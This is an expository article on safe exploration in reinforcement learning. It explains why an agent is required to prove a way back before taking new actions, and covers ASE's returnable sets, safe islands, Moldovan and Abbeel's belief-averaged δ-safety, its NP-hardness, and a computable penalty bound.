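# Proving an action safe when the way back from it is unknown: a circularity in safe reinforcement learning and its resolutions

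## Exploring an unknown environment without a fatal mistake

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behavior according to a numerical score. Safe exploration deals with agents that must never make certain mistakes, even while learning. One way to keep such an agent safe is to let it take a new action only after it has shown that a safe way back exists. This requirement is circular because the way back runs through situations the agent has never visited. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes this circularity and proposes an algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), to resolve it.

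### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings mathematically as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define an MDP as a list of five items, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and A is a finite set of actions. A state and an action the agent could take in it form a state-action pair, written (s,a). The transition probability T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. R gives the reward for each state-action pair.

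The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a given state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following it can expect.

The support of a state-action pair is the set of next states it can lead to with non-zero probability. If a step across a glacier ends on firm snow 98 times in 100 and in a crevasse twice, the support contains both the snow and the crevasse. An agent that may never make a fatal mistake should find out a pair's support before its exact probabilities.

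In ASE's setting, the agent knows R from the start but does not know T. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a negative reward marks a dangerous pair. Most work on reinforcement learning does not assume known rewards, but Roderick and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that engineers write the reward function themselves in many applications.

### Learning by trying everything

An agent that does not know T has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common approach is optimism, in which the agent assumes that anything unfamiliar is excellent, tries it, and then corrects its estimate. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how R-MAX, a well-known algorithm of this kind, adds a bonus equal to the highest reward available anywhere to every state-action pair that the agent does not yet know well enough. The bonus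 draws the agent to unfamiliar pairs, including fatal ones, until none remain. Roderick and colleagues ran R-MAX on a small grid world with islands of harmless cells among dangerous ones, and it entered 5,016 unsafe states on average. Model-based interval estimation, a more selective algorithm that explores only where a path to high reward might lie, still entered 85.

Such algorithms come with a guarantee about how fast they learn. The guarantee that matters most for ASE is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". A step counts as poor if the value of what the agent will do from its current state onwards is more than a chosen tolerance ε below the value of the best policy from that state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for a chosen failure probability δ, the number of poor steps in its endless run stays below some polynomial in the number of states,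 the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The crash may be one of these poor steps, because the definition limits neither when they occur nor how badly the agent does on them, as Strehl and colleagues stress.

This count compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current position. At the bottom of a pit every policy does equally badly, so an agent that has fallen in makes no further poor steps, and the guarantee still holds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out the same feature in a related criterion, asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's performance to converge to the best possible from its current position. They also prove that an agent with the stronger form of this guarantee in every computable environment must keep trying everything,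 and that with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has lost any recognisable opportunity to get itself destroyed. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no route to near-maximal reward for ever and that the agent cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, so it does not cover an agent that starts with some knowledge of its surroundings.

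Another family of guarantees measures regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy. If the comparison starts from the beginning, falling into the pit counts against the agent for ever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. A version of this example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, whatever policy the agent uses, its regret grows in proportion to time in one of the two possible arrangements.

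Regret theory therefore usually assumes that such traps do not exist. Either the agent is reset to its starting point at intervals, or it can reach any state from any other. The second condition is called "communicating": for every two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other in a finite expected number of steps. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) states explicitly that the purpose is to ensure the agent can always recover from one wrong action.

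Moldovan and Abbeel call the same property ergodicity and complain that authors present it as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a helicopter does not recover on its own after a crash, and skiers avoid going down into a valley that has no lift.

The word "ergodic" has at least three other meanings, which *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) sets out. A stream of rewards is ergodic if the average that one agent collects over unlimited time equals the average over unlimited numbers of agents at a single moment. A Markov chain, which is what remains of an MDP once the policy is fixed, is ergodic if every state can reach every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle. An MDP is ergodic, in one classical definition, if every deterministic stationary policy (one fixed action per state) leaves a single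 group of states among which the agent circulates forever. For example, an MDP with two rooms, where the agent can either stay or cross, is communicating because the agent can always cross. It is not ergodic in the classical sense, because under the policy "always stay" the agent never leaves the room it starts in, so each room is a separate group. The classical definition is much stronger than communicating, because it constrains every policy, while communicating requires only that some policy connects the states.

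### Danger that arrives late

In ASE's setting, the agent can easily avoid immediate danger because it knows the rewards and can avoid any state-action pair with a negative one. Delayed danger is harder to avoid. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who has just lost her balance. She is not hurt yet, and her reward at that moment may well be zero, but she is going to fall, and at the end of the fall every action available to her has a negative reward.

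So an agent can know every reward and still end in disaster, because it does not know which harmless-looking actions lead there. Suppose a long stride on the rope keeps the walker upright 49 times in 50 and tips her over the other time. Neither the stride nor being tipped is penalized, but once she is tipped, she will hit the ground whatever she does. The stride is dangerous because the tipped state is in its support, but the agent cannot tell this from the stride's reward.

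Roderick and colleagues account for delayed danger by defining safety over sets of state-action pairs. A set Z is closed if, for every pair in Z and every next state in that pair's support, Z also contains some action for that next state. An agent that starts inside a closed set and always picks its actions from the set can never leave it. Closure alone doesn't make a set safe, since the actions at the bottom of an inescapable pit also form a closed set. A safe set is a closed set in which no pair has a negative reward. The long stride belongs to no safe set, because it may put the walker in a state with no acceptable action.

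An edge pair of a safe set is a state-action pair whose state is in the set but whose action is not yet included there. The agent can safely be in that state, but it does not yet know whether it can safely take that action. A closed set is communicating if the agent can get from any state in it to any other without leaving the set. When the set is the whole MDP, this is the communicating property from regret theory.

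### What the agent has to know beforehand

ASE begins with an initial safe set, Z0, which is communicating and contains the starting state. For the tightrope walker, Z0 might consist of the platform where the real rope starts and a practice rope a few feet above the ground. Her first step onto the real rope is then an edge pair.

Somebody has to supply this set, or some equivalent knowledge. The agent has no data before its first step, and if nothing is known about any action, each one may be fatal. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a precise version of this for a simpler problem. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a ready-made policy whose reward is bounded above but not below. If the inputs come from a distribution with infinite expected distance from the familiar case, then for some reward function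 every algorithm that always commits in the first round incurs infinite expected regret in that round alone.

A safe option is not enough by itself, however. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent learns nothing by abstaining, and they show that when every input is far from the familiar case, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. The model captures only part of ASE's problem, because one round's choice does not affect the next round's input and so there are no return paths. Still, it suggests that Z0 must allow the agent to learn, since an agent that could only sit still there would survive without learning anything. Roderick and colleagues require Z0 to be communicating so that the agent can move around in it and try things out without getting stuck.

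What the agent learns inside Z0 has to tell it something about pairs outside, and for that it needs some assumption that similar pairs behave alike. Three mathematical tools recur in methods of this kind:

- A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true quantity with a chosen probability. The intervals that ASE computes from visits to a pair shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the width takes four times as many.
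- Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how fast a function can change: for some constant L, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. One measurement then bounds the function at every nearby point.
- A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. After a few measurements it yields an estimate at every point and a margin of uncertainty, which is typically wider far from the measured points.

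Several safe-exploration methods before ASE used Gaussian processes to represent the agent's uncertainty but assumed that each action's true effect was deterministic. They therefore could not model a stride that tips the walker over once in fifty attempts.

### Safe at each step, or safe for good

Suppose an agent's designer can guarantee that each step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent. If each step carries the same independent risk p of a fatal mistake, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.001 falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

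| Risk per step | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If p does not shrink, the chance of surviving an endless run is zero, however small p is. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and try to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum.

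A per-trip average can hide the problem completely. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot with two routes. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average, with a 1 per cent risk that somebody destroys the robot, while the long route earns 80 with no such risk. A robot that always takes the short route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in all. On the long route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning.

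Discounting also gives little weight to a fatal mistake that lies far in the future. With γ = 0.9, a fall a hundred steps ahead has less than one thirty-thousandth of the weight of a fall now, so an agent that only maximised discounted reward could almost ignore it. Roderick and colleagues make safety a separate, undiscounted requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must never take a dangerous action, however long it runs.

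Such a promise is possible, although the table seems to rule it out, because the risk in ASE comes from the chance that one of the agent's confidence intervals is wrong, rather than from each step. The agent computes at most m intervals for each state-action pair, so with |S| states and |A| actions it computes at most |S||A|m in total. If each one fails with probability at most δ/(2|S||A|m), the chance that any of them ever fails is at most δ/2. With 100 pairs, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, each interval may fail with a probability of at most one in twenty million. As long as all the intervals hold, the agent stays inside a safe set, and further steps add no risk.

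This presupposes that some actions have no disaster among their possible outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel think that too strict for most environments, since some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the machine, so they require only a chosen probability of being able to get home. Their objection is fair for helicopters. ASE's guarantee holds for a finite MDP in which some transition probabilities are exactly zero, which is an idealisation. Once the agent may run some risk, however, an action can be acceptable once but not repeatedly, and Moldovan and Abbeel show by example that safety must then be judged for whole policies rather than for sets of state-action pairs. If no risk is allowed, any policy that stays within a safe set is safe, so the agent can judge each pair once and for all.

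Roderick and colleagues combine the safety requirement with the learning guarantee and call the result Safe-PAC-MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action with a negative reward, and the number of its clearly sub-optimal steps stays below a polynomial, which now also involves two quantities that describe how the environment moves the agent about. The best policy overall might cross dangerous ground, so it would be an unfair standard for a careful agent. Roderick and colleagues therefore compare ASE with the best policy among those that keep to state-action pairs from which a safe way back to Z0 exists.

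## Why a safe action is required to have a way back

ASE's benchmark policy keeps to state-action pairs from which the agent can get back to its initial safe set, Z0. Roderick and colleagues write Z_safe for the set of these pairs. A pair (s,a) belongs to Z_safe if some policy, π_return, satisfies

P[ (sₜ,aₜ) ∈ Z0 for some t ≥ 0, and R(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ 0 for all t | π_return, (s₀,a₀) = (s,a) ] = 1.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and follows π_return from then on. If, with probability 1, it eventually reaches Z0 and never takes an action with a negative reward, then the pair (s, a) is returnable and π_return is its return policy.

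### What the definition requires

The part after the bar fixes the first action as a, because a is the new action under test and π_return might never choose it. The agent follows π_return from the next state on. The reward of a still counts, since "all t" includes t = 0. "All t" also includes every step after the agent reaches Z0, but this adds no difficulty, because Z0 is a safe set and the policy can stay in it.

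A single policy has to cope with every outcome of every step. It can choose different actions in different states, so if a gust can push a tightrope walker either left or right, π_return can contain a correction for each. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) defines return for a robot that may skid or slip, but in terms of a sequence of actions instead of a policy. Taken literally, this definition would not let the robot respond to the direction of a skid, but the robot re-plans as it goes.

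An agent can be certain to return with probability 1 without being guaranteed to return within any fixed number of steps. Suppose the walker has to turn round on the rope, each attempt works with probability 0.3, and a failed attempt leaves her where she was. The chance that she is still facing the wrong way after 20 attempts is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, and it tends to zero with further attempts, so she eventually turns round with probability 1. The same holds in any finite closed set where the agent has some chance of getting back from every state, because it cannot leave the set and so always gets another try. But if she has a one-in-a-million chance of falling off the rope at each attempt, the probability of return drops below 1 and the pair is not returnable.

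A pair is returnable if a return policy exists in the true environment, even if the agent does not know that policy. The agent also does not have to be able to reach the pair. A rooftop from which the walker could climb down to Z0 satisfies the formula even if she can never climb up to it. Roderick and colleagues rule out such cases by separately assuming that Z_safe is communicating, on the grounds that only journeys starting in Z0 matter.

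### Why the returnable pairs form a safe set

Roderick and colleagues prove that a returnable action never leads to a state where no action is returnable. Without this guarantee, Z_safe would be of little use. Take a returnable pair (s,a) outside Z0 and any next state s′ in its support, and let a′ be the action that π_return chooses in s′. Let q be the probability that an agent starting with (s′,a′) and following π_return fails, either by never reaching Z0 or by taking a dangerous action. An agent starting with (s,a) then fails with probability at least T(s,a,s′)·q. If T(s,a,s′) were 0.02 and q were 0.1, (s,a) would succeed with probability at most 0.998. But (s,a) is returnable, which means it succeeds with probability 1, so q must be 0 and (s′,a′) is returnable too.

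Since this holds for every next state, Z_safe is closed. The argument is slightly different for pairs in Z0, which have already returned at t = 0. Their next states also lie in Z0, where a safe action is always available. No returnable pair has a negative reward, so Z_safe is a safe set.

This lets the agent prove that an action is safe forever by showing that its consequences all lead back, without danger on the way, to a place it already knows to be safe. The agent doesn't have to follow the consequences indefinitely.

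### Staying safe without returning

However, an agent can avoid danger without having a way back. Suppose the rope ends at the balcony of a well-stocked flat, and the balcony door locks behind anyone who enters. The walker could live there for ever without harm but never return to her starting platform. The pairs inside the flat form a safe set, yet none of them is in Z_safe. Roderick and colleagues call such a region a safe island. They require a way back mainly because an agent could get stuck on an island and act sub-optimally for ever.

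*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulates a rover on a 120 by 70 metre stretch of Martian terrain, with a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. One version of the rover avoided slopes that it estimated were too steep, but did not check whether it could return. It soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next measurement point, and explored very little. The full algorithm, SafeMDP, also required a way back, and explored over 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach.

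Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement in one version of their method, for continuous state spaces, where whole sets of states are hard to track. They say that the robot is still safe at every moment but is no longer guaranteed to complete its task. This fits the view that the return requirement serves performance. But their safety claim seems to require that the robot always have a harmless action available, such as standing still. Otherwise, the robot could enter a state like the walker's loss of balance, which is harmless in itself but leaves no safe action. A return requirement rules out both these states and islands.

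### True and false safe islands

The detailed argument for requiring return distinguishes two kinds of safe island. A true safe island has no safe exit, while a false one has a safe exit that the agent has not yet proved safe. Roderick and colleagues consider a hypothetical agent that enters any region it can prove harmless without first proving that it can get back.

On a true safe island, this agent can still satisfy the PAC-MDP guarantee, just as an agent at the bottom of a pit can. No safe policy leaves the island, so the agent only has to learn to do as well as possible there.

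Suppose the flat has a fire escape that leads safely back to the platform, but the walker does not know whether it will hold. This makes the flat a false safe island. Suppose also that the walker earns a reward of 0.1 per step in the flat and 0.5 per step on the platform. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the descent takes one step and earns nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Staying is therefore worth 3.5 less than leaving, which exceeds a tolerance of ε = 1, so every step the walker spends in the flat is a poor one.

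She will not use the fire escape until she has proved it safe. Z0 had a practice rope to learn from, but a small island like the flat may contain nothing similar enough. She may therefore stay for ever, in which case the number of poor steps will exceed any polynomial bound. This argument depends on the island offering too little evidence. If she could test an identical staircase indoors, she might eventually prove the fire escape safe and leave. The agent cannot count on finding such evidence, so Roderick and colleagues require it to establish a return path before it adds a state-action pair to its safe set.

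This rule only postpones entry to a false safe island. The fire escape really is safe, so the pairs in the flat are returnable and belong to Z_safe. The agent may enter the flat once it has proved that it can get out. A true safe island lies outside Z_safe, so the agent never enters it.

Roderick and colleagues exclude true islands for a different reason, since entering one does not violate the guarantee. If Z_safe included them, the best policy in Z_safe might lead onto one, and an agent that had to match this policy would have to go there too. It would then have to tell true islands from false ones. One safe exit shows that an island is false, but to show that it is true the agent would have to examine every possible way out and find that none is safe. Roderick and colleagues accept that an exhaustive algorithm could do this in theory, but they expect it to be impractical in many real settings,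 so they exclude true islands to avoid the work.

### The price of excluding one-way doors

The exclusion can greatly reduce the reward the agent earns. Suppose the agent can earn at most 0.1 per step on its side of a one-way door, and 1 per step forever, with no danger, on the other side. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1, and going through the door is worth 9 if the crossing takes one step and earns nothing. ASE stays, and none of these steps count as poor under its guarantee, because the benchmark policy is not allowed through the door either.

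A designer who knows that the far side is good cannot solve this by adding it to Z0, because Z0 has to be communicating and no policy leads back through the door. The designer could instead start the agent on the far side, and the pairs there would then be returnable. So whether a pair belongs to Z_safe depends partly on where the agent begins, and a pair outside it need not be dangerous. For example, a rule like this one would have prohibited sending any rover to Mars, because those trips were all one-way.

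Requiring a way back rules out good one-way doors, but it also protects the agent from barren islands, where every reward is zero and there is no exit. An agent that entered one would lose all the reward it could still have earned in Z0, and, as with a fall into a pit, the PAC-MDP count would hardly reflect the loss.

### Where the agent returns to, and why

Other methods also require a way back, but not all to the same kind of place. Moldovan and Abbeel require a way back to a home state. Their example is a helicopter whose operator may recall it at any time, perhaps because fuel is running low. In their model, recall is random and comes after about 100 steps on average with the discount factor they use for small grid worlds, 0.99. A safe island does not help a helicopter that has to land at home before its fuel runs out. In this setting, the ability to return is part of safety itself, and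 the agent may have to use it.

In SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues require the rover to be able to return to the set of states it had established as safe before the latest expansion, so that it doesn't get stuck in a state with no safe way out. That earlier set met the same condition with respect to the one before it, and each return is certain, so the rover can work its way back through the sets to where it started. ASE uses the same shortcut. The definition of Z_safe refers to Z0, but in practice the agent only has to find a way back to its current safe set, which is communicating and contains Z0.

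The requirement to return can also determine when exploration is complete. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) sets the goal of expanding the region that the agent has proved it can safely reach and return from until it covers, up to a tolerance ε, all the states that might still meet that condition. Some systems cannot achieve this, for example because the agent cannot steer close enough to the boundary of the region it has proved safe.

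*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a region of attraction, a set of states from which a system converges to a goal state without ever leaving the set. Its example is a self-driving car that tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre and must be able to recover to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane, so that it can keep collecting data and learning. The region depends on the policy, so changing the policy can change which states are safe. ASE's definition is less strict about the policy, requiring only that some return policy exists.

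### Slow returns and nearly certain ones

The definition of Z_safe sets no deadline, so it allows returns that take too long to be useful. For example, suppose an agent starts at the far end of a corridor, 20 cells from the exit, with a strong wind blowing against it. Each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the wind pushes the agent back one cell, or leaves it in place if it is already at the far end. The agent gets out with probability 1, but it needs 3²¹ − 43 steps on average, or about 10.5 billion. At one step per second, that is more than 330 years. Shinde and colleagues point out that the expected return time is finite in their setting, but it is also finite in this corridor.

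A slow return would not help a helicopter that is short of fuel. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their condition, which requires the agent to be able to get home within a fixed number of steps. A slow return is also a problem for learning, because the agent may have to travel repeatedly between the place where it gathers evidence and the place where it uses it. ASE handles this with a separate assumption about travel times.

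Under the definition, whether ASE can accept a return that succeeds with probability 0.999 depends on the source of the remaining 0.001. If it is the chance that the agent has drawn a wrong conclusion from its measurements, ASE can tolerate it, within the total failure probability δ for the whole run. If it is a chance in the environment itself, such as one crossing in a thousand going wrong, the state-action pair is not returnable and ASE must avoid it. The probability of return that Moldovan and Abbeel choose covers both kinds of uncertainty. In their simulation of Martian terrain, exploration was impossible when they set this probability to 1.

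The definition also does not depend on what happens in the one case in a thousand when the agent fails to return. The walker may fall, or a door may lock behind her in a comfortable flat, and in both cases the probability of return is 0.999. The requirement that the agent never come to harm rules out the action that risks a fall. The action that risks locking her in is ruled out only by the decision to leave out true safe islands, and a designer who cared only about harm might allow it. The agent would never be harmed, although repeating the action would make it ever more likely to get stuck.

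## A way back that exists but is not known

Whether a pair is returnable depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know. The agent can be certain that some return policy exists without knowing which policy it is. Moldovan and Abbeel based their definition of safety on this difference.

They describe the agent's ignorance by a belief, written β, which is a probability distribution over all the environments the agent might be in. The agent starts at a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy, π_o, until its operator recalls it at a random time T. It then switches to a return policy, π_r, from whatever state S_T it has reached. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

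there exists a π_r such that E_β E_{π_o,T} [ P(the agent reaches s₀ | it starts from S_T and follows π_r) ] ≥ δ.

The probability inside the brackets is the chance of getting home in a particular environment. The formula averages it over outbound trips and recall times, and then over environments, weighted by the belief. A cautious designer sets δ close to 1 in this definition, where it is the required chance of success, but close to 0 in ASE's guarantee, where it is the permitted chance of failure.

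Because safety is averaged over recall times, a plan can count as safe even if it leads into an inescapable pit. With γ = 0.99, the operator recalls the agent before step 400 with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.982. A plan to walk into the pit at step 400 is therefore 0.98-safe, provided the agent can always get home before then. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent would not carry out this plan, because it replans after every step, and the plan fails the test once the pit is fewer than 390 steps away.

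### One return policy for all environments

In the definition, "there exists a π_r" stands before the average over environments. The agent has to settle on one return policy, and that policy has to work in enough of the environments that the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel contrast this with a condition that puts the two the other way round:

P_β( in the agent's environment, there exists a π_r that brings it home with probability 1 ) ≥ δ.

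Here each environment may have its own return policy, as if the agent were told which environment it was in before starting back.

Their example has two environments, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent can go from its start S to a state B, where one branch leads through a state U and the other through a state L. Only the branch through U leads back to S in one environment, and only the branch through L does in the other. A return policy exists in both, so the weaker condition holds even for δ = 1. But an agent recalled at B has to choose a branch. If it chooses U with probability p, it returns to S with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. Going to B is therefore unsafe at any level much above 0.5.

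The example depends on the wrong branch being a trap. If the agent could return from it to B, it could try one branch and then the other, and would get home in both environments.

At δ = 1 the weights in the belief don't matter, because an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if all of them do. A single policy therefore has to succeed with probability 1 in every environment the agent has not ruled out. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies this requirement for finite lists of environments.

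### Learning during the return

In Moldovan and Abbeel's notation, a policy consists of a probability π(s,a) for each action in each state, so the return policy can respond to the agent's current state but not to what the agent saw earlier on the way. Memory would not help in the example with U and L anyway, because the agent cannot distinguish the two environments until it has entered a branch, and by then it may be trapped.

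Memory would help if the agent could step from B to a window, see which branch is open, and step back to B. A policy with memory would then get home with probability 1. A memoryless policy would still succeed only half the time, because it would choose between U and L with the same probabilities whatever the agent had seen. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability* contains a similar example, in which each guess reaches the target in only one environment and the agent must first work out which environment it is in. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a case in which a policy with infinite memory does better than any policy with finite memory.

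Moldovan and Abbeel's condition can thus reject a trip that an agent with memory could make safely. Frequent replanning avoids some of these rejections. If the agent can see from S which branch is open, it updates its belief, and going to B becomes safe under the new belief. But the condition still does not count information that the agent would find only after the step it is judging, such as the view from a window next to B.

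### Why the number of visits can matter

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which safety cannot be ensured by labelling each state-action pair as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones. Two policies both begin with action a in the start state S and pass through a state B. One then alternates between a and b and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats an action c forever and ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. Since both policies use the pair (S,a) and the state B, neither the pair nor the state can be labelled safe or unsafe.

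Repetition causes the difficulty. Suppose a jump traps the agent one time in ten and otherwise returns it to where it started. The agent is still free with probability 0.81 after two jumps and 0.729 after three. At a safety level of 0.8, it may jump twice but not three times, a limit that no label on the jump itself can express.

ASE can still label individual pairs because it requires return with probability 1, so no risk accumulates. SafeMDP, the rover algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, labels single states for a similar reason. In its model, the agent knows where every action leads and is uncertain only about a fixed property of each state, such as the steepness of the ground.

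Both methods can still be wrong, but risk from ignorance does not grow with repeated visits the way risk from chance does. For example, one bridge might be sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise collapse the first time anyone crosses it, while another has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at every crossing. A single crossing is equally risky on both, but the agent's probability of surviving ten crossings is 0.9 on the first bridge and about 0.35 on the second.

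### Why the average environment is misleading

An agent that replaced its belief with a single average environment could not distinguish these two bridges, since the average chance of getting across is 0.9 for both. Averaging makes repeated crossings of the first bridge look more dangerous than they are. It can also make a trap look safe, as in an example from Moldovan and Abbeel where two environments are equally likely. Always taking action a is unsafe under that belief but safe in the average of the two environments.

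For example, suppose the agent is behind a gate that is either unlocked or permanently jammed, with equal probability. Its true chance of getting out is 0.5, however often it pushes. The average environment replaces this single unknown fact with an independent 0.5 chance of success on each push. There, the agent gets out within ten pushes with probability 0.999 and is certain to get out eventually.

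### Why the exact condition is hard to check

The agent therefore has to work with the whole belief, and this is computationally expensive. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard: a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof translates one of these problems, called 3SAT, into a question about return. 3SAT asks whether a formula such as

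(U₁ or U₂ or not U₃) and (not U₁ or U₂ or U₃)

can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Each bracket is called a clause.

In the translation, the agent can go directly from its home, D, to a distant state S. The way back leads through one row of three states for each clause, with one state for each term. The agent must pass through one state in every row, and it can leave a state only if the corresponding term is true. It does not know which variables are true, and its belief gives every combination of truth values the same probability.

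A return policy chooses one term from each clause in advance. In the formula above, a policy that chooses U₂ both times gets the agent home in half of the eight combinations. One that chooses U₁ and then U₃ works in a quarter of them, and one that chooses U₁ and then "not U₁" never works. With K variables, if some combination makes the formula true, a policy that chooses terms true in that combination succeeds with probability at least 1/2^K. If no combination does, every return policy always fails. A fast way to decide whether the trip to S is safe at level 1/2^K would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

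Strictly, this shows that it is hard to decide whether a given outbound trip is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel say their theorem is about whether any δ-safe policy exists, but in their construction one always does, because the agent can stay at D, which is trivially safe.

The formula also shows the effect of the order of the quantifiers. Six of the eight combinations make it true, so some route home is open with probability 0.75, but the best single return policy succeeds with probability only 0.5.

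The problem is hard because the transitions are unknown. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel show that when the transition probabilities are known, the problem reduces to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They also relate the problem to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see its full state. An unknown environment can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

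Results on POMDPs suggest that giving the policy a memory would not make the computation easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes deciding whether a good enough policy exists as NP-complete for memoryless policies. For policies that use the whole history, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe to be harder. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) finds that the corresponding problem for policies that can take account of the time is NP-complete for every subclass of POMDPs it considers except ordinary MDPs.

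Using memory can also fail to help in practice. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) acknowledges that history-dependent policies can in principle earn more reward across a weighted set of models, but in its experiments the existing algorithms for finding such policies found worse policies than its own algorithm, which ignores history.

### A stricter condition that the agent can compute

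Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one that is quick to check. Any policy that passes the stricter test is also δ-safe, although some δ-safe policies fail it. The method uses the average environment after all, but it adds a penalty for uncertainty. If p(s,a,s′) is the average of P(s,a,s′) under the belief, the penalty is

σ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} E_β[ min(0, P(s,a,s′) − p(s,a,s′)) ].

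For each next state, this averages over the belief how far the state's probability falls below its mean, counting zero for environments where it doesn't fall below. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the pair's transition probabilities exactly, and negative otherwise. The theorem in the conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has "max" instead of "min". This must be a misprint, since a positive σ would raise the estimate rather than lower it, and the algorithm in the same version has "min".

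The formula comes from a worst case. An exact correction would multiply each difference P − p by the agent's chance of getting home from s′ in that environment. This chance is hard to compute, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The correction is lowest when the chance is 1 for every next state that is less likely than average and 0 for every one that is more likely, and this lowest value is σ.

Take the gate again, and suppose the agent believes that it is unlocked with probability p. The penalty for a push is then σ = −2p(1 − p). Let v be the estimated chance of getting home from behind the gate. In the average environment, a push succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, so

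v = −2p(1 − p) + p·1 + (1 − p)·v, which gives v = 2p − 1.

| Belief that the gate is unlocked | True chance of return | Average environment without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In this example the penalty doubles the probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same doubling in a simulated grid world, where a move that was safe with probability 0.8 passed their test only when δ was 0.6 or less. The bound is therefore most useful when the agent is already fairly sure of its way back, and it guarantees nothing when the probability of a way back is 0.5.

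With the penalty in place, the computation splits into two steps. In the first, the agent looks for the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the average transition probabilities, in which reaching home earns 1 and ends the trip, and every action elsewhere earns σ. The solution also gives, for each state s, a lower bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from s. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state, so the agent can compute its return policy without knowing where it will be when it is recalled.

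In step two the agent looks for the outbound policy that maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for exploring, subject to

E Σ_t γᵗ [ (1 − γ)·v(S_t) + γ·σ(S_t,A_t) ] ≥ δ.

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the first term averages the chance of getting back over recall times. The second term is a penalty for uncertainty about the outbound trip. This constraint can be combined with any exploration method that adds bonuses, including R-MAX.

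The optimal policy in step two usually chooses at random among several actions, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that this sometimes made the agent wander inefficiently. Their agent instead takes the one with the best safety value. It then observes the result, updates its belief and repeats both steps.

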